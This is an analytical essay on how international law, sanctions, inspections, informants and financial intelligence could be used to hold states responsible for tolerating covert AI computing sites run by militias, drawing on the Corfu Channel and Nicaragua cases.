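Measures that need no force are a better test of willingness. A government that can't storm a compound can often still cancel the company's contracts, refuse its next import permit or tell a bank to freeze its account. If it does none of these things, inability is a weak explanation, and it is weaker still if the government awards the company new contracts, as Iraq did with its fibre-optic network. Some cases will remain hard to classify. For example, a minister who leaves a site alone because a militia has threatened his family could act in theory, but few people would call his inaction permission.

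Ministries can also pursue conflicting aims, as they reportedly did over a protected mining farm in Iran, so establishing which official knew what, and when, makes more sense than asking what "the government" wanted.

International judges have accepted inability as a defence. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) describes a case in which Uganda accused Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of tolerating anti-Ugandan rebels near their border. The judges found that neither country had been able to stop the rebel groups there and declined to treat Zaire's inaction as toleration.

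A state's quick response can count as evidence that it knew about the activity. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the International Court of Justice examined an American claim that Nicaragua was letting weapons through to rebels in El Salvador. Nicaragua had taken steps to close off an airstrip around March 1981, and the court considered its promptness a strong indication that the airstrip had been used for arms traffic.

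Under this reasoning, a government that closes a site the day after a warning may seem to admit that it knew about the site all along, so its lawyers might advise it to stall. Investigators who mainly want the site closed could promise not to hold prompt cooperation against the government.

### How judges inferred what Albania knew

The leading case on a state's knowledge arose from the deaths of 45 officers and sailors on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice (1949) still held Albania responsible, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The judges relied on several principles, including every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

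The judges would not assume that Albania knew what was in its waters just because it controlled them, and control alone did not shift the burden of proof. But a state's control of its territory prevents foreigners from collecting direct evidence, so the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

Albania's behaviour was part of that evidence. It had guarded the channel closely since May 1946 and fired towards British cruisers. After the minefield was discovered, it protested against the British minesweepers but not the mines, and it opened no investigation.

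The judges also asked whether anyone could have laid the mines unseen. The work would have taken at least two hours, close to the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the court's experts tested whether observers would notice a blacked-out motor ship. The observers, at a lookout point, clearly saw and heard it.

Investigators could ask the same question about a computing site. A government would struggle to claim that none of its officials had noticed a 10 MW site, with its large grid connection or daily fuel deliveries. A site with 100 H100s could easily go unnoticed, so investigators would need a document or a witness to show that officials knew about it. They can create such a document themselves by sending the government a letter with the address and the reasons for suspicion, after which it cannot claim ignorance.

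Even with the Corfu evidence, the judges voted only 11 to 5 against Albania, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). One dissenter doubted that indirect evidence was enough to hold one state responsible towards another (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*).

### Informants and how to protect them

Encrypted messages don't protect an informant if the authorities have a camera behind his desk. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the authorities couldn't tell who had talked. During the visit, each employee could compare the employer's declarations with what he had seen at work.

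This would suit a state that wants to prove its innocence, but a state that protects a militia is unlikely to send the militia's technicians to such a meeting. The realistic informants then are people who have left or who travel, such as a foreign engineer who installed the cooling or an accountant who has moved abroad. They may need asylum, as Baker and colleagues also suggest, and relatives at home may need protection before an informant can speak safely. Investigators should also be careful about publishing a document that only two or three people could have copied.

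Rewards can persuade people to share what they know. American securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case against the bank Merrill Lynch, in which three whistleblowers received $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement. A militia would pay no settlement, so a government would have to fund the reward. The US State Department has offered up to $10 million for information that disrupts Hezbollah's finances.

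Large rewards and the hope of asylum also encourage people to make things up. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account at the Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted he had invented it. CIA officers had not questioned him before the war. Baker and colleagues' rule of paying only for allegations that somebody can independently confirm is sensible, but confirmation may take years in a closed country.

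### Following the money

Banks report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit, which can share information with its counterparts abroad. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's report that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

A bank might well question a multimillion-dollar order for 100 H100s but would have little reason to question the monthly bill for one rented server. Financial intelligence is therefore probably more useful after a discovery, once investigators have a company name and can find out who funds it.

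Payments can also show why officials did nothing. If a ministry rents the warehouse, or a police chief's son receives a monthly fee from the operator, it is hard to believe that the state was powerless. The host state's financial intelligence unit may refuse to help, and cash leaves few records. Investigators would then have to work abroad, with the server seller's bank and the correspondent banks that handle international dollar payments.

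### Why inspections depend on consent

Inspectors could find out what is in the building, but a foreign team normally needs the state's permission to enter, which the state can give in advance by joining a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority.

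As Baker and colleagues note, no member has ever used this power. One likely reason is that an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The timetable would also suit chemical plants better than servers. The host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it lets them into the site. That is too short to dismantle a chemical plant unnoticed, but two people could load an eight-chip server into a van within an hour. The host does have to record vehicles leaving the site, but in this case the host is itself suspected of allowing the activity.

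No treaty provides for challenge inspections of AI sites, and a state that tolerates a militia has little reason to sign one that did. The Security Council can order inspections without a state's consent, as it did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but only with nine votes and no veto. Iraq still obstructed the inspectors for years.

Entering a site abroad without the state's permission is generally illegal, even for a good cause. Three weeks after the Corfu explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 mines loose. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The judges unanimously found that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, although they relied on what it had revealed. A foreign government that raided a server room could likewise be right about the servers and still have broken the law.

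### When a militia's conduct counts as the state's

Albania was responsible for its own failure to warn the ships. Claiming that the militia's acts are legally the state's acts is more serious. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

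Article 4 covers state organs, including any body that has that status under the country's own law. Iraqi law makes the Popular Mobilisation Forces part of the armed forces, so if one of their brigades runs a site in its official capacity, its conduct is legally Iraq's. Under Article 7, this holds even if the brigade disobeys orders. Article 4 doesn't cover a commander's private company. It also doesn't cover a state-owned company doing ordinary business, because state ownership alone doesn't make a company's conduct the state's.

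Under Article 8, the conduct of a group outside the state counts as the state's own if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control is necessary. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels. The judges held that this did not make the rebels' abuses American acts, because that required "effective control" of the particular operations.

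In its 1999 *Tadić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The state must help to organise or plan the group's military activities in general, as well as fund and equip it, but it need not order each operation. The International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, in a case about the Srebrenica genocide.

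Suppose a ministry gives a militia five AI servers and teaches its staff to use them, and the militia then uses them in a cyberattack. The attack does not count as the state's under either test unless the state did much more, but the gift itself may still be illegal. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a note on the later compensation judgment against Uganda, explains this distinction. Uganda owed nothing for damage caused by rebel groups that it did not control and had not failed to watch. It could owe compensation for damage linked to its own unlawful support for another group, the Congo Liberation Movement. A delivery note for servers may therefore help investigators more than trying to prove who commanded the militia.

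### Which duties already cover compute?

None of these rules was written with AI accelerators in mind, but some are broad enough to cover them.

| Rule | What states must do | Does it cover compute? |
|---|---|---|
| **Corfu Channel duty** | Not knowingly allow their territory to be used against other states' rights | Yes, if somebody uses the site for something like a cyberattack on another state |
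| **UN sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida** | Freeze the listed groups' assets and deny them resources | Yes, and the Security Council has expressly included resources used for internet hosting |
| **Resolution 1373 (2001)** | Deny funds, economic resources, safe haven and any active or passive support to those involved in terrorism | Probably, since a server is an economic resource |
| **Resolution 1540 (2004)** | Give no support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and control related materials | Only if the compute could help with such a weapon |
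| **Proposed limits on AI compute** | Declare chips and restrict large training runs | These are proposals, and no such treaty is in force |

Whether a government has broken the Corfu duty depends on what the group does with the site. A government that knowingly lets a militia use a site to translate its magazine has not broken the duty, because the translation violates no other state's rights. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN expert group listed a similar rule among its voluntary norms.

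Resolution 1373 covers more because it prohibits support for the group itself, however the group uses that support. But it neither defines terrorism nor lists the groups it covers. The United States regards Kata'ib Hizballah as a terrorist organisation, but the group is not on a UN list, and the Iraqi government pays many of its fighters. Both governments could therefore claim to comply with the resolution even if one treated a server room run by the group as illegal and the other treated it as lawful.

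Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or group that isn't acting under a state's lawful authority in the activity concerned. Even a militia with official status can therefore be a non-state actor in activities the state hasn't lawfully authorized. The resolution doesn't cover ordinary AI use, so its definition applies there only by analogy.

*From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract, proposes to close part of the gap by building on states' existing duties. States would regulate cloud companies according to the severity of the risk, what is known about it, and how much control and leverage the company has, though the abstract does not argue that the companies themselves have a general duty under international law. A state could then show diligence by requiring customer checks, record keeping and, in some cases, suspension of accounts. This seems a reasonable reading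 of where the law could go, but it would rely on a government that protects a militia to regulate that militia's supplier.

### Reports or blacklists?

Under Resolution 1540, states report their own laws and controls to a Security Council committee, which records the answers and matches states that need help with others that offer it. By the 2016 review, 176 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report, but the reports mostly describe laws on paper. The committee has counted more such laws over time, but many also implement treaties, so it is hard to say how many the resolution caused. There is even less evidence on whether officials enforce them.

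The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, is harsher. Its assessors visit countries and judge whether their rules work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" with an action plan, and the worst cases go on a blacklist. The FATF can't fine anyone, but listing puts pressure on a country because banks and investors treat it as risky. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

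There is better evidence that listing countries changes what they do. The political scientist Julia Morse found in a 2019 study that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner. Pakistan is the most relevant example, because critics had long accused it of protecting armed groups. While it was on the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. They also convicted Sajid Mir, a wanted member of the same group whom Pakistani officials had reported dead. But Pakistan was also under American pressure, so the convictions can't be attributed to the list alone, and earlier detentions of Saeed had not lasted. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the blacklist for years.

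For AI compute, self-reporting would be easy to start and might help a government that lacks expertise, but it would do little about one that is lying. A public list could put pressure on governments that tolerate covert use, but it would have less leverage than the FATF's, because almost every country needs foreign banks and far fewer need AI chips. A compute list, like the threat of American penalties, would influence Malaysia more than a government that depends on a militia and imports few accelerators. Adding the subject to the FATF's existing assessments, as a question about who can supply services to terrorist groups, would probably work better than a new list.

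### Secret evidence and unfair accusations

Intelligence agencies may know about a site but be unable to reveal how they know. In August 1981, an American diplomat asked Nicaragua to stop the flow of arms to El Salvador. Daniel Ortega, the head of Nicaragua's government, asked for reports that would help control it. The diplomat refused because sharing them would compromise American sources.

The same secrecy weakened the American case in court. The United States had published a paper that withheld specific intelligence reports, and it did not take part in that stage of the proceedings. The International Court of Justice used press reports only as supporting evidence and gave no weight to unnamed diplomats. It accepted that some aid had reached the rebels from Nicaraguan territory until early 1981, but found the evidence for later military aid very weak.

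Investigators can often use a secret tip to find evidence that they can publish. If an intercepted call reveals an address, they can look for the importer's shipping papers or interview a former contractor. Where that fails, they could show the intelligence to a small panel of experts from several countries, though the public would still have to trust the panel. Courts can also strike down sanctions when the evidence is kept secret. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down sanctions on a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him.

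A false accusation could ruin a legitimate company, and it would make later true accusations easier to dismiss. Investigators can first share their findings privately with the company and the state, giving them a chance to explain an odd import or a shared director. An official might then warn the militia running the site, but investigators can limit the damage by securing foreign bank and shipping records before they contact the government.

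Selective enforcement is harder to fix. Governments that run sanctions and blacklists tend to be more lenient with allies, and critics complain that rich financial centres escape the FATF's lists. A government accused of sheltering an AI site will point to another country that does the same without penalty, and it may be right. Published criteria and assessors from several regions would help, but only if the accusers' allies sometimes fail the assessment too.

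### What proof does each response need?

Stronger responses need better evidence, because mistakes do more harm.

| Response | Proof it should need | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Private question to the government** | A credible lead and an address | An official warns the group, which moves the machines |
| **Formal warning with a deadline** | Evidence of the site and its operator | The government stalls |
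| **Refusing a chip licence or suspending an account** | Reasonable suspicion about the real user | An honest customer loses access |
| **Sanctions on a company or official** | Documented links to the group | The group sets up another company |
| **Public listing of the state** | A pattern of toleration, judged by published criteria | The whole population bears the cost |
| **Legal claim against the state** | Knowledge beyond reasonable doubt and a breach of a duty | The case takes years and the state may not pay |

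Governments don't have to work through the table in order. A state is generally free to refuse an export licence without proving that anyone broke international law, so it can stop the next shipment long before it could win in court. A countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act in response to another state's breach, needs much more proof, because a state that takes one on a mistaken accusation has itself broken the law. Court victories can also be slow to have any effect. Albania and Britain did not settle the compensation in the Corfu Channel case until the 1990s.

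When findings are unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts, and then investigating the suspicious site more closely. They also consider partial penalties, so that a state can't get away with a series of small, ambiguous violations. This is reasonable among states that have agreed to the system in advance, but a partial penalty for an unproven offence would look like coercion if it were imposed on a state that hadn't agreed.

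The response should also depend on why the government failed to act. If officials did not know about the site, a private letter may be enough. A government that cannot confront the militia needs outside help, such as foreign banks freezing the operator's money or suppliers cutting off its spare parts. In that case, sanctions on the state could weaken the officials who want the site closed. Penalties make most sense when officials received a specific warning and had the means to act on it, and records show they took payments from the people they are protecting.
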